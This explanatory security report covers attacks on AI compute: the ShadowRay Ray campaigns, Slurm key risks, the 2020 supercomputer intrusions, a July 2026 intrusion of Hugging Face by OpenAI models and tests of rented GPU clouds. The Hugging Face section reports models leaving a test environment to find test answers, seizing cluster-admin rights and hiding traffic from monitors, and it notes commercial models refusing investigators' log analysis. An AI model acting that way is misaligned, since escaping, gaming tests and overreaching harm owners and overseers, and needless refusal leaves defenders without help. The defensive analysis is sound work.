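In March 2024 Oligo reported that attackers were taking over Ray clusters whose job service was open to the internet, and named the campaign ShadowRay. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, lists victims in education, cryptocurrency and biopharma. Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters, most with several servers, and put the total number of servers affected in the thousands.

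Ray's dashboard keeps a history of jobs, which gave the researchers unusually direct evidence of what the attackers had done. The oldest malicious job they found dated from 5 September 2023, almost three months before the flaw was publicly recorded as CVE-2023-48022. The histories were also useful to the attackers, because old commands sometimes contained passwords and keys.

In November 2025, Oligo's researchers described a second campaign by different attackers. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first report. The larger figure includes honeypots, which are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only that some of the other servers were vulnerable or already compromised, and did not publish a total for the compromised ones.

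The evidence is much stronger for some kinds of harm than for others.

| Harm | First campaign | ShadowRay 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen computing time | Miners or backdoors on most of the clusters Oligo identified | Miners running, including on a cluster of more than 1,000 servers |
| Stolen passwords | Job histories show attackers copying password hashes | Oligo reports the theft of a production database's login |
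| Cloud and service keys | Within the attackers' reach | Within the attackers' reach |
| Models and source code | Within the attackers' reach | Within reach, including a 240 GB archive on one network drive |
| Altered models | Possible, none reported | Possible, none reported |
| Attacks on other organisations | None reported | Victims' servers used to find more Ray clusters and to overload websites |

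Attackers could have done serious damage with the keys in the third row. In the first campaign, Oligo found credentials for OpenAI, the payment company Stripe, the messaging service Slack and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Someone with the Hugging Face tokens could have replaced a company's published models with altered ones, which other people would then have downloaded. Oligo reported the OpenAI tokens to OpenAI, but did not show that an attacker had used any of these keys.

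News coverage has sometimes blurred the distinction between data that attackers could have stolen and data they are known to have stolen. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* describes attackers mining compromised systems for whole repositories of source code and models. Lumelsky and Elbaz say that attackers *could* have stolen the models they found. The 240 GB archive held years of one company's work, and a victim in that position would have to assume that someone had copied it, but finding the archive on a compromised machine does not establish that anyone did.

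In 2024 Oligo valued the machines that might have been compromised at almost $1 billion, based on cloud rental prices of up to $858,480 a year for one machine. That figure measures what the machines were worth to their owners, not what the attackers earned. The attackers' ranks in public mining tables are better evidence that they profited. One attacker in the first campaign ranked 148th of 3,216 miners in a pool, and the group behind ShadowRay 2.0 reached first place in a pool of just over 100.

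The attackers in the second campaign spread through a cluster by using Ray to run their program on every server. They needed no other flaw, because Ray ran the program just as VMware's hosts carry out commands from an intruder in vCenter. On the cluster of more than 1,000 servers, the miners used all the processor capacity of about 60% of the machines. Renting that cluster would have cost more than $3 million a year.

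Elsewhere the group was more discreet. It typically took about 60% of a machine's capacity, gave its programs the names of ordinary system services, and hid its GPU use from Ray's dashboard. Lumelsky and Elbaz think the campaign may have been running since September 2024, which would mean it went unreported for more than a year. They also think the attackers used a language model to write some of their code. This is plausible, but they infer it only from the code's structure and unusually thorough comments.

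The group stored its software on GitLab, a public site for sharing code, until GitLab removed the account on 5 November 2025. The group reappeared on GitHub five days later. When GitHub blocked that account on 17 November, the group opened another within two hours. Removing accounts was unlikely to end the campaign while so many clusters remained open.

A later mining operation made the theft harder to detect. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes an intrusion that Elastic Security Labs observed in late October 2026. The attackers entered through an exposed Ray service, gained root access to the host and installed software that could survive a restart. They also altered the NVIDIA library that monitoring tools use to read the state of a GPU, so the tools showed the GPUs as idle, with false temperature and power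 readings.

An operator who watches only those figures would think the equipment was idle. Power meters outside the server should still show the real load, since a GPU cannot mine without drawing electricity. The same problem arose with the ESXi flaw that let Armory Castle avoid the audit log. Once an intruder controls the host, defenders need a measurement that comes from outside it.

### Whether open job submission is a flaw

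Researchers reported five vulnerabilities in Ray to Anyscale in 2023. Anyscale fixed four and rejected the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, which was that Ray required no login to submit jobs. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) explains that Ray is meant to run whatever code its users send, and that anyone allowed to contact the dashboard already has permission to run code. Anyscale places the security boundary around the cluster and holds the operator responsible for maintaining it.

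Anyscale had considered adding a login but decided against it because users might rely on a "facade of security" and neglect network security. It accepted that reasonable people could disagree and promised to add authentication in a future release as an extra layer.

Oligo's reply was mostly about how people use Ray. The industry specialists it consulted did not know that the dashboard accepted jobs. Some ready-made deployment files, and Ray's own Kubernetes guide, encouraged users to expose the dashboard on all of the machine's network interfaces. Data scientists often set up these clusters, and Oligo did not think they should have to be security experts.

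The dispute also made the problem harder for defenders to find. The organisations that run the CVE system mark a contested record as disputed and do not decide who is right. Many scanning tools skip disputed records, so a company could scan its systems and get no warning. There was also no corrected version to install. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), an entry in Google's database of open-source flaws, was still marked as disputed in October 2026, with a severity score of 9.8.

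Anyscale was right that this was a design choice and not a programming error. A cluster on a properly isolated network was not open to these attacks, and requiring a login would not have made it safe to put Ray on the internet. But the design left network isolation as each operator's only defence, and thousands of operators did not have it. Oligo sells software that detects such attacks, so it has an interest in emphasising the danger. The job histories are still good evidence that the danger was real, and Anyscale conceded much of the practical argument when it later changed Ray.

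### The authentication Ray added

Anyscale introduced a login for Ray three days after the second ShadowRay report. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, calls it a missing layer in Ray's security. From version 2.52.0, a cluster can require every server and user to present a secret string, called a token. On a cluster that does, someone who finds the dashboard cannot submit a job without the token.

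Saglam presented this as a step towards making Ray secure by default, but it was off by default in version 2.52.0. Within a week, that default had its own vulnerability number, CVE-2025-34351. GCVE's *GHSA-gx77-xgc2-4888* (2025) records the vulnerability and the vendor's plan to change the default.

That change has come in stages. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns authentication on by default for clusters that a program starts on the developer's own machine. In that version, a cluster started manually without a token still runs without a login, though Ray displays a warning. Version 2.61 extends the default to all clusters. Operators of older versions don't get these defaults until they upgrade, and some of the exposed clusters probably belong to people who have forgotten about them.

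A single token also does little to limit what a thief can do. Everyone who uses the cluster holds the same token, so it does not identify who sent a request. It does not expire, and Ray stores it in plain text. To replace it, the operator has to restart the cluster with a new token and give that token to every user. Locking out a thief during a long training run therefore means stopping the job, and an operator may be tempted to wait, as Microsoft was when it stopped replacing its consumer signing keys.

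Operators who run Ray on Kubernetes can do better by using Ray's support for Kubernetes permissions to grant each person access separately, which lets them withdraw one person's access without disturbing anyone else's. Version 3.0 of Red Hat's platform for AI workloads automatically applies network isolation and authentication to every Ray cluster that customers create. This moves the decision about security from the data scientist to the platform's designers, who are more likely to know what the dashboard can do.

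On 17 August 2026 CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting a separate Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, and gave US federal agencies three days to fix it. According to The Next Web, an attacker could reach Ray through a user's web browser, without connecting directly to the Ray service. A developer's browser is usually inside the trusted network, so a firewall that blocked outsiders from Ray was not enough on its own. Ray 2.52.0 had fixed the flaw nine months earlier. CISA did not say who the victims were or what the attackers took, and it listed any use in ransomware as unknown.

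### Slurm's shared key

Slurm has always had to identify who submitted each job, because it was developed for supercomputers that many research groups share. It usually relies on a separate program called MUNGE, which runs on the cluster's servers. When a researcher submits a job, MUNGE on the login server creates a credential that contains the researcher's identity and is valid for a few minutes. MUNGE on the controller checks the credential, and Slurm runs the job under the researcher's own account, so the operating system gives the job the same file permissions as the researcher.

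Both copies of MUNGE must use the same secret key. Ordinary users cannot read it, but anyone with root access to a server that holds it can, and can then create credentials for any user. Gaining root access to one such server may therefore be enough to impersonate users across the cluster. Slurm has offered its own alternative to MUNGE since 2023, which also depends on a shared key.

The MUNGE key is harder to protect than a vCenter signing key, which can stay on the management server. A cluster with 1,000 servers may have 1,000 copies of its MUNGE key, all on machines that run users' code.

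SchedMD has fixed several kinds of flaw in Slurm that could give a user more privileges than the administrator intended. MUNGE's developers fixed a related flaw in 2026.

| Year fixed | Weakness | What it could allow |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Faulty handling of credentials (CVE-2022-29500) | An ordinary user acts as the account that runs the controller |
| 2023 | Timing errors in file handling (CVE-2023-41914) | A user takes over, overwrites or deletes files |
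| 2023 | Unsafe database requests (CVE-2023-49934) | An attacker sends their own commands to the accounting database |
| 2024 | Faulty authentication in an optional feature (CVE-2024-48936) | An attacker runs programs inside other users' jobs |
| 2025 | Faulty permission check in the accounting system (CVE-2025-43904) | A coordinator, who manages one group's users, makes someone a full Slurm administrator |
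| 2026 | Memory error in MUNGE (CVE-2026-25506) | A local user extracts key material and impersonates anyone, including root |

These entries describe possible attacks and do not record actual intrusions. An attacker generally needed an account on a Slurm cluster, or a position inside its network, to exploit these flaws, whereas anyone on the internet could submit a job to an exposed Ray cluster.

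The 2025 flaw could affect more than one cluster, because anyone listed as an administrator in a shared accounting database may have that status on every cluster the database serves. Such a person could cancel or reprioritise other teams' jobs, but would need further access to read those teams' files.

Full control of the controller is more serious. SchedMD recommends running the controller under a dedicated account instead of root, but warned in its 2022 advisory that access to this account is enough to run programs as root. The daemons on the servers need root rights to start jobs under any user's name, and they accept the controller's instructions. Where the operator has enabled login tokens, the same account can also issue them for other users.

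An intruder with that access could act as any researcher and so copy checkpoints, change the training program or cancel every job. An operator who suspects that someone has taken over the controller therefore has to repair it and also replace the shared key on every server.

### The supercomputer intrusions of May 2020

The best-known attack on shared research clusters came years before ShadowRay and relied on stolen logins. On 11 May 2020 the operators of ARCHER, the UK's national supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, closed it after finding that intruders had compromised its login servers. The same day, universities in the German state of Baden-Württemberg closed five clusters, including the Hawk supercomputer in Stuttgart. Over the following days the Leibniz centre near Munich, the Jülich research centre and the Technical University of Dresden restricted or shut down systems, and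 the Swiss national centre cut off outside access.

The intruders used researchers' credentials for SSH, the standard program for logging in to a remote computer. Many researchers hold accounts at several centres, and some use the same key for all of them. SSH keys let a researcher move between machines without typing a password each time, and an intruder who copies an unprotected key can do the same. The security team of EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, described attackers hopping from one victim to another in this way. Some centres found that the intruders had replaced the SSH program, which would have let them collect the logins of everyone who used it.

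EGI described two incidents and could not say whether they were connected. In one, the attackers used academic computers to mine the cryptocurrency Monero, in some cases only at night, when staff were less likely to notice. The purpose of the other incident was less clear. Several of the centres were supporting research on COVID-19 at the time, which led to speculation about espionage, but the centres did not publish evidence that anyone had taken research data.

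Public accounts do not attribute the intrusions to a flaw in Slurm or any other scheduler. Many of the affected centres used Slurm, though ARCHER did not. A scheduler cannot tell a researcher from someone using that researcher's login. File permissions limited each stolen account to what its owner could open. But replacing the SSH program required root rights, and on a Slurm cluster an intruder with those rights could also have taken the shared key, which would have exposed every user's jobs and files.

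The longest interruption to research came when the centres had to close their login servers because they could not tell which accounts were safe. NIST's later guidance for supercomputers treats these servers as a separate zone. ARCHER stayed closed to users for more than a week, and its operators cancelled all existing passwords and SSH keys. To log in again, users needed both a new password and a new key protected by a passphrase, so a stolen key alone was no longer enough.

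Jülich also began requiring users to specify the network addresses from which each key could be used. A thief who copied a key from a researcher's laptop would then also have to connect from the researcher's network. This is inconvenient for people who travel and does not stop an intruder already inside that network, but it makes it much harder to move between centres with a single stolen key.

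## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face's Kubernetes clusters

In July 2026 a set of OpenAI models that had left a test environment broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A single machine credential gave them full administrative rights over several of the company's Kubernetes clusters. The intruders who closed Europe's supercomputers in 2020 had similarly moved between centres using researchers' keys that worked in several places.

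Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew which models were responsible. On 27 July it published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), in which it was unusually frank about its own mistakes.

### From one worker to several clusters

According to a summary reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), investigators recovered about 17,600 actions that the models took between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. They reconstructed the actions from logs on an outside machine that the models had used as a base, and compared them with Hugging Face's own records. The total therefore includes actions the models took before they reached Hugging Face's systems, where they spent roughly two and a half days.

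Hugging Face believes the models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. The models got in through the software that processes datasets people upload to the site. One flaw exposed files on a worker (a program that does this processing), including the passwords and keys it used. Another let the models run their own code on the worker. This software has to process files from strangers, so it is exposed to attack in much the same way as the emulated devices a hypervisor offers its guests.

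Most of the damage followed on Saturday 11 July. The times below come from *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis by Delinea, which sells access-management software, and *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), by the Italian IT company noze.

| Time on 11 July (UTC) | What the models gained |
|---|---|
| 10:10 | The worker's own Kubernetes credential |
| 19:53 | Root access on the server beneath a pod |
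| 19:59 | Read access to an internal database, through a stored password |
| 20:23 to 21:32 | The cluster's secrets, including one object that held 136 keys |
| 21:23 | A connection to the company's private network |
| 22:43 | Cluster-admin rights on two clusters |

The models took about twelve and a half hours to get from one worker's credential to control of two clusters. A weakness in the cloud setup helped them early on. Cloud providers run a metadata service that gives each rented server temporary credentials, and Hugging Face's pods could reach it. A pod could therefore get its server's credentials, which carried more rights than the pod's own.

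### No admission rule against privileged pods

After Kubernetes has checked that an account may create pods, it can apply admission rules to the pod itself. An admission rule can reject privileged pods, which have extra rights over the server they run on, but Hugging Face had no such rule.

The models had obtained credentials for a storage driver, a program that connects pods to their disks. The driver's account could create pods anywhere in the cluster, far more access than most programs need. The models used that permission to start a privileged pod and gained root access on the server running it. They then spread to eleven servers and installed programs that restarted if someone removed them. *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, an analysis on the security blog trackr.live, notes that deleting the pods alone would not have removed the intruder.

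Narrowing the storage driver's permissions would have closed this route, and so would an admission rule blocking privileged pods. The rule protects more because it also covers accounts whose permissions nobody has reviewed. But it needs exceptions, since storage and network drivers often have to run privileged pods. If Hugging Face had exempted everything the storage driver's account created, the models could still have started their privileged pods.

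### One credential for many clusters

Hugging Face used an internal connector to give other systems access to its clusters. The connector used one credential for all the clusters, and the company had mistakenly given its account full administrative rights, so anyone who held the credential was cluster-admin on every cluster that accepted it. The models obtained the credential from the cluster's secrets on the evening of 11 July. They gained control of two clusters within one second of each other, then reached most of the others that accepted it.

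Separating the clusters therefore offered little protection, as with VMware sites that share one signing key. A shared credential also makes an intrusion harder to investigate because, as Delinea points out, it does not show the operator which cluster used it.

The object with 136 keys had a similar weakness on a smaller scale, because anyone allowed to read one of its keys could read them all. One key was for Hugging Face's private network, which runs on software from Tailscale. The models used it to enrol 181 devices, which could reach internal systems that Hugging Face uses for automated testing. Tailscale found that nobody had exploited a flaw in its software, but wrote that it should still have been able to prevent the intrusion.

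Tailscale suggests two ways to avoid keeping so many long-lived keys where programs can read them. A vault can issue credentials that expire soon after use, though setting one up takes a lot of work. Or a separate server can add the credential to each request, so the program making the request never holds it. Tailscale sells a product that does this. Neither method helps much if the vault or server accepts requests from any program an intruder might control.

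### A signing key among the cluster's secrets

The secrets also included a private key for signing identity tokens, which posed the same danger as the vCenter key that Armory Castle copied. Hugging Face saw the models use forged tokens only to read private datasets of their own. The models got into the other clusters with the connector's credential, not the signing key, but the key could have exposed any service that accepted tokens signed with it.

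Encrypting the stored secrets would not have helped, because Kubernetes decrypts a secret for any account with permission to read it, and the models had such an account. This encryption protects against someone who steals the disk or a backup. trackr.live argues that the signing key should have been in dedicated hardware or a separate signing service, where programs could request signatures but never read the key.

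That design is still vulnerable if an intruder takes over a program with unrestricted access to the signing service, because the intruder can then have it sign false tokens. The service therefore has to check what each token would permit, for whom and for how long, before signing it. An intruder could still misuse whatever the service allows, but only until the operator cut off the compromised program.

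Cleaning up after a stolen key is difficult too. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) describes a second incident, inside OpenAI, on 19 July. OpenAI had already investigated the earlier activity and revoked credentials, but a different model found signing-key material left over from that activity and used it to become cluster-admin on OpenAI's own Kubernetes. It also gained access to the company's secrets manager and cloud accounts.

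### What the models reached and what they left unchanged

Among customer content, Hugging Face found only five datasets that the models had opened. The datasets' names and files suggest that they contained answers to the test. The models also read records of searches on the dataset server. Dubach warns that the figure of five is easy to misread because it excludes the company's own systems. The models read an internal database and many service credentials, and gained permission to change a small set of source-code repositories.

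According to Horatau's summary of OpenAI's later technical report, the models ran code on 41 dataset workers and copied four private repositories. OpenAI describes administrator-level access to one Kubernetes cluster, whereas Hugging Face describes several. Hugging Face's account is probably more complete because it has the better view of its own clusters. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent investigation based on public evidence, adds that the models searched Hugging Face's Slack messages.

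The evidence that the models changed nothing important is stronger for some systems than for others:

- Hugging Face compared its published packages and container images with their expected fingerprints, and they matched.
- The internal database's audit log recorded no changes from the compromised servers, and network records showed no bulk copying.
- A review of the repositories found no unauthorised changes. The models had proposed a change in order to probe the build system, but other controls stopped them from altering its scripts.
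- For public models and datasets, the company reported no evidence of tampering, which is a weaker statement than a successful check of every file.

Several controls worked throughout. Hugging Face's systems refused 84 operations against its stores of credentials and cluster keys. The models could not connect to the main production database. They tried cloud commands that would have changed or deleted resources, but only in a trial mode that tests permissions, and the server's account lacked the necessary rights.

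The models' apparent purpose also limited the harm. A ransomware group with the same access might have deleted every workload. Storm-0558 similarly opened far fewer mailboxes than its stolen Microsoft key allowed. An operator assessing its risk should therefore count everything an attacker could have destroyed with such credentials, not only the five datasets.

Most of this account comes from Hugging Face, the victim. In its review of the timeline, noze noted that no independent forensic team had confirmed it. However, Hugging Face published several facts that reflect badly on the company, including the connector's excessive rights, and OpenAI's report matches the main sequence of events.

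### Why the alerts did not bring a response in time

Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion. Several security tools produced warnings, and an AI system that sorts them linked them together as signs of an attack. But the system did not rate the alert as serious enough to call the engineer on duty. According to the timeline, Hugging Face lost "precious time" as a result.

noze describes the problem as a failure to connect the signals, but Hugging Face's own account puts the failure one step later. The distinction affects the repair. Better analysis would not have helped much if nobody received the result, especially over a weekend. The last recorded action came almost 40 hours after the models gained cluster-admin rights, and by then the security team had cut their network access.

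The monitoring tools had little to detect because the models presented valid credentials in the normal way, but the requests came from unexpected places. Requests using credentials that belonged to Hugging Face's servers came from outside hosting companies, and requests using keys meant for pods came from networks that the pods never used. The company had records of these origins, but its systems did not check them before granting access.

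The models had also encoded much of their traffic and hidden it in ordinary public services. Investigators found only about a quarter of the secrets the models had taken through a simple search of the logs, and found the rest after working out the encoding.

Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the logs, and finished in hours what it said would usually take days. The first commercial models it tried refused to process the attack data because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and ran it on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to test a model they can run themselves before they need one.

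### Repairs matched to faults

Hugging Face announced some repairs on 16 July and more in the timeline. The last column gives the risk that each repair leaves.

| Fault | Repair | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset software exposed files and ran an uploader's code | Closed both routes | A new flaw could expose another worker |
| Pods could obtain their server's credentials | Blocked the metadata service for all pods | An intruder with root access on a server may still reach it |
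| No admission rule against privileged pods | Added stricter admission controls | Exceptions for system software may be too broad |
| One connector credential gave full rights on many clusters | Shut down the connector and began rebuilding it | The new one needs separate credentials with narrower rights |
| Programs relied on long-lived stored keys | Replaced the keys and gave more programs individual identities | Each identity may still have too many rights |
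| A signing key was readable among cluster secrets | Replaced the key | An intruder could copy the new key if it is stored the same way |
| Valid credentials worked from unexpected places | Committed to stricter origin checks and alerts | An intruder can send requests from a compromised server inside the network |
| A serious alert did not reach the engineer on duty | Changed paging to call someone within minutes on any day | The monitoring system still has to rate the alert correctly |

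Blocking the metadata service probably gave more protection for the effort than any of the other repairs. Delinea considers it the most effective single way to break the attack chain, because it stops code in a pod from easily acquiring the server's identity. It would not have protected the passwords that the first flaw exposed, one of which gave access to the internal database.

Replacing credentials took the most work. Hugging Face replaced every token and key its infrastructure used, including those on clusters the models had never entered. Many keys were stored together and worked across several systems, so the company could not rule out that the models had copied any given key. It also rebuilt the compromised servers, and wiped and rebuilt one core cluster as a precaution.

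A stolen signing key can keep working after it is replaced because services that check tokens often cache the list of keys they trust. According to trackr.live, a forged token can work until the service refreshes its list or the token expires, whichever comes first. An operator needs to know how long each service caches the list to determine when the stolen key stopped working.

### Ordinary faults and machine speed

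Security engineers disagree about how much the use of AI mattered. Horatau regards the incident as an ordinary failure of architecture and operations. He writes mainly about OpenAI's own systems, where he finds familiar faults such as credentials shared between workloads that were supposed to be separate. He thinks much of the models' apparent ability came from the combination of the models and a badly designed environment. noze likewise attributes the spread inside Hugging Face to common configuration errors.

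*Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026), a short post about the timeline, calls the attack "very sophisticated". The hidden communications support that description, but the models gained control of the clusters through simpler steps, mostly by reading a credential and using it.

Hugging Face accepts that the weaknesses were ordinary but ends its timeline with a different lesson: "Machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts* (Lorica, 2026) argues that people have limited time and attention, whereas an AI agent can try thousands of routes, abandon the failures with little effort and continue. Tailscale adds that security teams used to treat a large store of readable keys as a low-priority problem, and can no longer safely do so.

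Delinea argues that a company may examine a storage account with too many permissions, a shared credential and a readable key separately, and decide that each is tolerable. Different teams often own them, so nobody sees that together they open a route from a dataset worker to every cluster. An attacker who can test many combinations is more likely to find that route. Only 271 of the recovered actions, about 1.5%, belonged to the phases in which the models moved through Hugging Face's internal systems.

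The record supports the argument about persistence better than the argument about speed. On 11 July, the busiest day, the models averaged about five actions a minute. A person could not think through that many for a whole day, but a simple script can send far more. Twelve and a half hours is also within reach of human attackers, since UNC3944 could go from a help-desk call to ransomware within hours. Lorica cites better evidence of a speed advantage from another intrusion, in which AI compressed an estimated two weeks of human work into less than ten hours, though the comparison depends on that estimate.

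Persistence did help the models get past at least one defence. A filter on the dataset software rejected their early attempts to fetch data from forbidden addresses, but they kept trying and found a route it did not cover. People do this too, but they may give up or move to an easier target. One incident cannot show how often a human group would have found the same path, and Delinea itself thinks a human could have used the decisive faults.

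The controls that blocked the models did not depend on how quickly the models worked. An account without permission to delete a server is refused on its thousandth attempt just as it is on its first. This supports Horatau's emphasis on architecture. AI may also change which repairs come first, because a fault that attackers rarely have the patience to exploit becomes more urgent when AI makes persistence easy.

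The models' speed mattered most once they had the connector's credential, because they reached the second cluster only a second after the first. They had gained root access on a server almost three hours earlier, enough time for an engineer to intervene if the monitoring system had recognised the attack and alerted one. Separate credentials would have forced the models to break into each cluster individually, giving the engineer more time to stop them.

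## Tests of rented GPU clouds in 2026

Hugging Face could repair its clusters because its own staff administered them. Many AI companies instead rent clusters, often from neoclouds, which specialise in renting out GPUs. Renters depend on the provider to configure the shared network, the management software and the small computers inside each server. In 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis tested 25 GPU providers and found that customers of some could see or reach other customers' systems, usually because of old software or a wrong setting.

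### How SemiAnalysis tested the providers

Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, describe tests of 32 clusters between April and July. The providers supplied the clusters, and the testers worked from a customer's position. They looked for wrong settings and for flaws that were already public, some for more than three years. Often they only had to compare a version number with the oldest safe version. They disclosed no new flaws when they published on 30 August.

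The most serious finding was that one tenant could run code in another's systems. The testers controlled both tenants in that case, but elsewhere they saw information about real customers, including banks, universities, AI laboratories and a national intelligence agency.

SemiAnalysis told every provider what it had found and gave each one 90 days to act. Every provider met its deadline. In each case, either the provider confirmed the fix in writing or the testers checked it themselves. The testers' own checks are stronger evidence than a provider's written confirmation. When a provider was slow or hostile, SemiAnalysis told that provider's customers and investors.

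The article describes individual cases but does not report how many of the 25 providers had each fault, so the evidence does not fully support its title. It does not name most of the providers, which makes the findings hard for outsiders to check. The sample was also not random, because SemiAnalysis, which tracks 323 providers (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026, *ClusterMAX 3.0*), could test only those that gave it a cluster. The most careless providers may have been the least willing to provide one.

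SemiAnalysis also sells market data and consulting. It published the security findings about three weeks before a new edition of its provider ratings. In the first edition, Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) stated that clients' payments do not affect the ratings. Providers also have an interest in how findings are worded. In April 2026 one provider's marketing team asked SemiAnalysis twice to remove or rephrase an earlier finding about its network. The firm kept the finding and corrected the date of the test.

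Some support comes from outside the firm. *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds* (Prior, 2026) reports that Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, wrote in November 2026 that some "top" neoclouds lacked a basic understanding of how to isolate tenants. Wendell did not name them, and Databricks is a customer of Nebius, one of their competitors. The maker of the software involved in the most serious finding has also confirmed what SemiAnalysis reported about it.

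### A Kubernetes control plane shared between tenants

That software is vCluster, an open-source program that gives each tenant its own API server and what looks like a separate Kubernetes cluster. But in one provider's setup, a single underlying cluster owned all the servers and ran every tenant's pods, so its central software had authority over every server and pod.

The testers could see other tenants' namespace names, server labels and the available hardware from inside their own tenancy. They could not access anyone's data this way, but they could tell that tenants were sharing machines, so they looked further. The cluster's software was more than two years out of date, and the network rules that should have blocked traffic between tenants were not properly in force. Every server's kubelet, the agent that starts and stops pods, had an address on the public internet.

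Nanos and colleagues identified three possible ways to move from one tenant to another, and built a working demonstration of one in an afternoon. None of the faults was unusual. As at Hugging Face, an attacker could combine several faults that a provider might have tolerated separately.

One of the other tenants sold access to open-weight AI models, partly through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many such companies. An intruder there could have read users' prompts and might have altered the models' answers. Altered answers are especially dangerous to developers who let AI agents run commands without approval, because an agent might run commands the intruder had inserted. The damage could have spread to people who had never heard of the provider. SemiAnalysis presents this as a possibility and reports no attack on that tenant.

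The provider fixed the problem mainly by upgrading vCluster and following its maker's recommendations, after several reminders over a few months.

vCluster's reply, *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026), says the company's documentation had advised against sharing servers between unrelated customers. It says providers often confuse giving a tenant its own control plane with isolating its workloads. A separate control plane lets a tenant choose its own Kubernetes version and settings, but it does not stop a program that escapes from its container from reaching another tenant's work on the same server. Preventing this requires separate servers for each tenant, on a separate network.

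vCluster sells software for setting up such servers, so it has an interest in the advice. But the reasoning follows from how containers work, since containers on one server share an operating system however many API servers sit above them. CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, ran into the same limit. Its early service gave each tenant a namespace on a shared cluster, and according to vCluster the company spent years building a replacement.

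### One token for every tenant's monitoring data

Another provider gave SemiAnalysis a monitoring dashboard for its four servers that also showed a different tenant's machine. The provider corrected this, but the testers then found that the dashboard's token could read every tenant's logs and measurements, because the provider had filtered what each customer saw on the screen but had not restricted access to the database behind it.

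The token exposed how busy each tenant's GPUs were, the names of projects and pods, storage use, the number of requests to AI models, and readings from firewalls and switches. Some tenants were resellers, and the testers could see their customers as well. The intelligence agency was one of the tenants whose data was exposed.

SemiAnalysis does not report that the token could change anything or open a tenant's files, so this was a smaller breach than control of the cluster. But names and network details help an intruder choose a target, and logs can contain passwords, as Ray's job histories did. The measurements may be sensitive on their own, because a competitor could see when a company started a large training run and how many GPUs it used.

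Microsoft had made a similar mistake in its old directory interface, which accepted genuine tokens without checking whether they belonged to the directory being opened. vCluster advises providers to enforce tenancy in the database as well as on the dashboard. If each tenant's token works only for that tenant's records, a badly configured dashboard will show an error or an empty chart instead of another tenant's data.

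### Partition keys on the GPU network

GPUs in different servers exchange data over a separate, very fast network, often InfiniBand. Several tenants may share this network, so the provider separates them with partition keys, numbers that determine which machines can communicate. Other keys protect the network's administration, for example by preventing a tenant's server from changing a switch's settings.

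SemiAnalysis found two clusters where the provider had created a private partition for the tenant but left the default partition open. On one of them, the key protecting the network's central directory was also wrong. The testers could list 532 host names and connection points, some of which identified other customers. This showed that the boundary between tenants was open, but the testers stopped there and did not establish how much a hostile tenant could have done.

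On the other cluster, the testers could detect 80 machines but could not get their own four servers to exchange test messages. The provider had not set a key to protect the network devices' settings. It said it had rushed to hand over the machines before it finished preparing the cluster.

Providers have to test deliberately for networks that are open to strangers, because a network with this fault can still work well and give nobody a reason to complain, whereas a customer would soon complain about servers that cannot communicate with each other. In principle, the provider can simply try to reach a machine outside the tenant's partition and confirm that the attempt fails.

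In June 2026 NVIDIA described ready-made security profiles for the software that manages its InfiniBand networks. One sets partition keys for clouds with several tenants, and a stricter one also sets the administrative keys. The software then keeps checking the settings and scores them. These checks should catch the omissions that SemiAnalysis found, if the operator chooses the right profile. The new features also make the management software more important to protect, because an intruder who controls it might be able to change every tenant's partition.

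### DPUs within a tenant's reach

Ethernet networks in these clouds often rely on DPUs to separate tenants. The DPU's default mode is designed for a trusted server administrator and leaves a private connection open from the server to the DPU. This is reasonable in a company's own data centre, where the same staff run both. But in a GPU cloud, a customer who rents a whole server usually gets root access, so the administrator is the tenant the DPU is supposed to restrict.

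Nanos and colleagues looked for this connection at only a handful of providers and found it on at least one server. They do not report using it to take over a DPU. A tenant who took over a DPU could tamper with its firmware (the permanent software that runs the device), the virtual switch that keeps customers apart, and the switch's traffic rules.

Zero-trust mode closes the private connection, and the server's administrator cannot turn the mode off. However, according to NVIDIA's documentation, operators can apply the mode's restrictions one at a time, so a provider needs to confirm that it has blocked both the private connection and firmware changes from the server. In NVIDIA's zero-trust design for bare metal, administrators manage the DPU over a separate network, through the card's own BMC. That network needs the same protection as the one for the servers' BMCs.

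### What reinstalling a server leaves behind

A cloud provider normally wipes a server's disks and reinstalls its operating system before renting it to the next customer. This does not necessarily affect the DPU, which keeps its own operating system and firmware on the card, or the BMC, whose firmware is also stored separately. A tenant who altered either one could leave the change in place for the next customer.

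In research published in 2019, the security company Eclypsium rented a bare-metal server from IBM's SoftLayer service and made two changes to its baseboard management controller (BMC). It harmlessly altered a single bit in a comment in the BMC's firmware and created an extra administrator account. Eclypsium then returned the server and used a different customer account to rent machines until it got the same one back, which it confirmed from the serial number. IBM's cleaning process had removed the extra administrator account but not the altered firmware.

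The BMC still had its old logs, so a new customer could learn something about the previous one. Its root password was also unchanged, so anyone who had learned it while renting the server could have used it later if they had a network path to the BMC.

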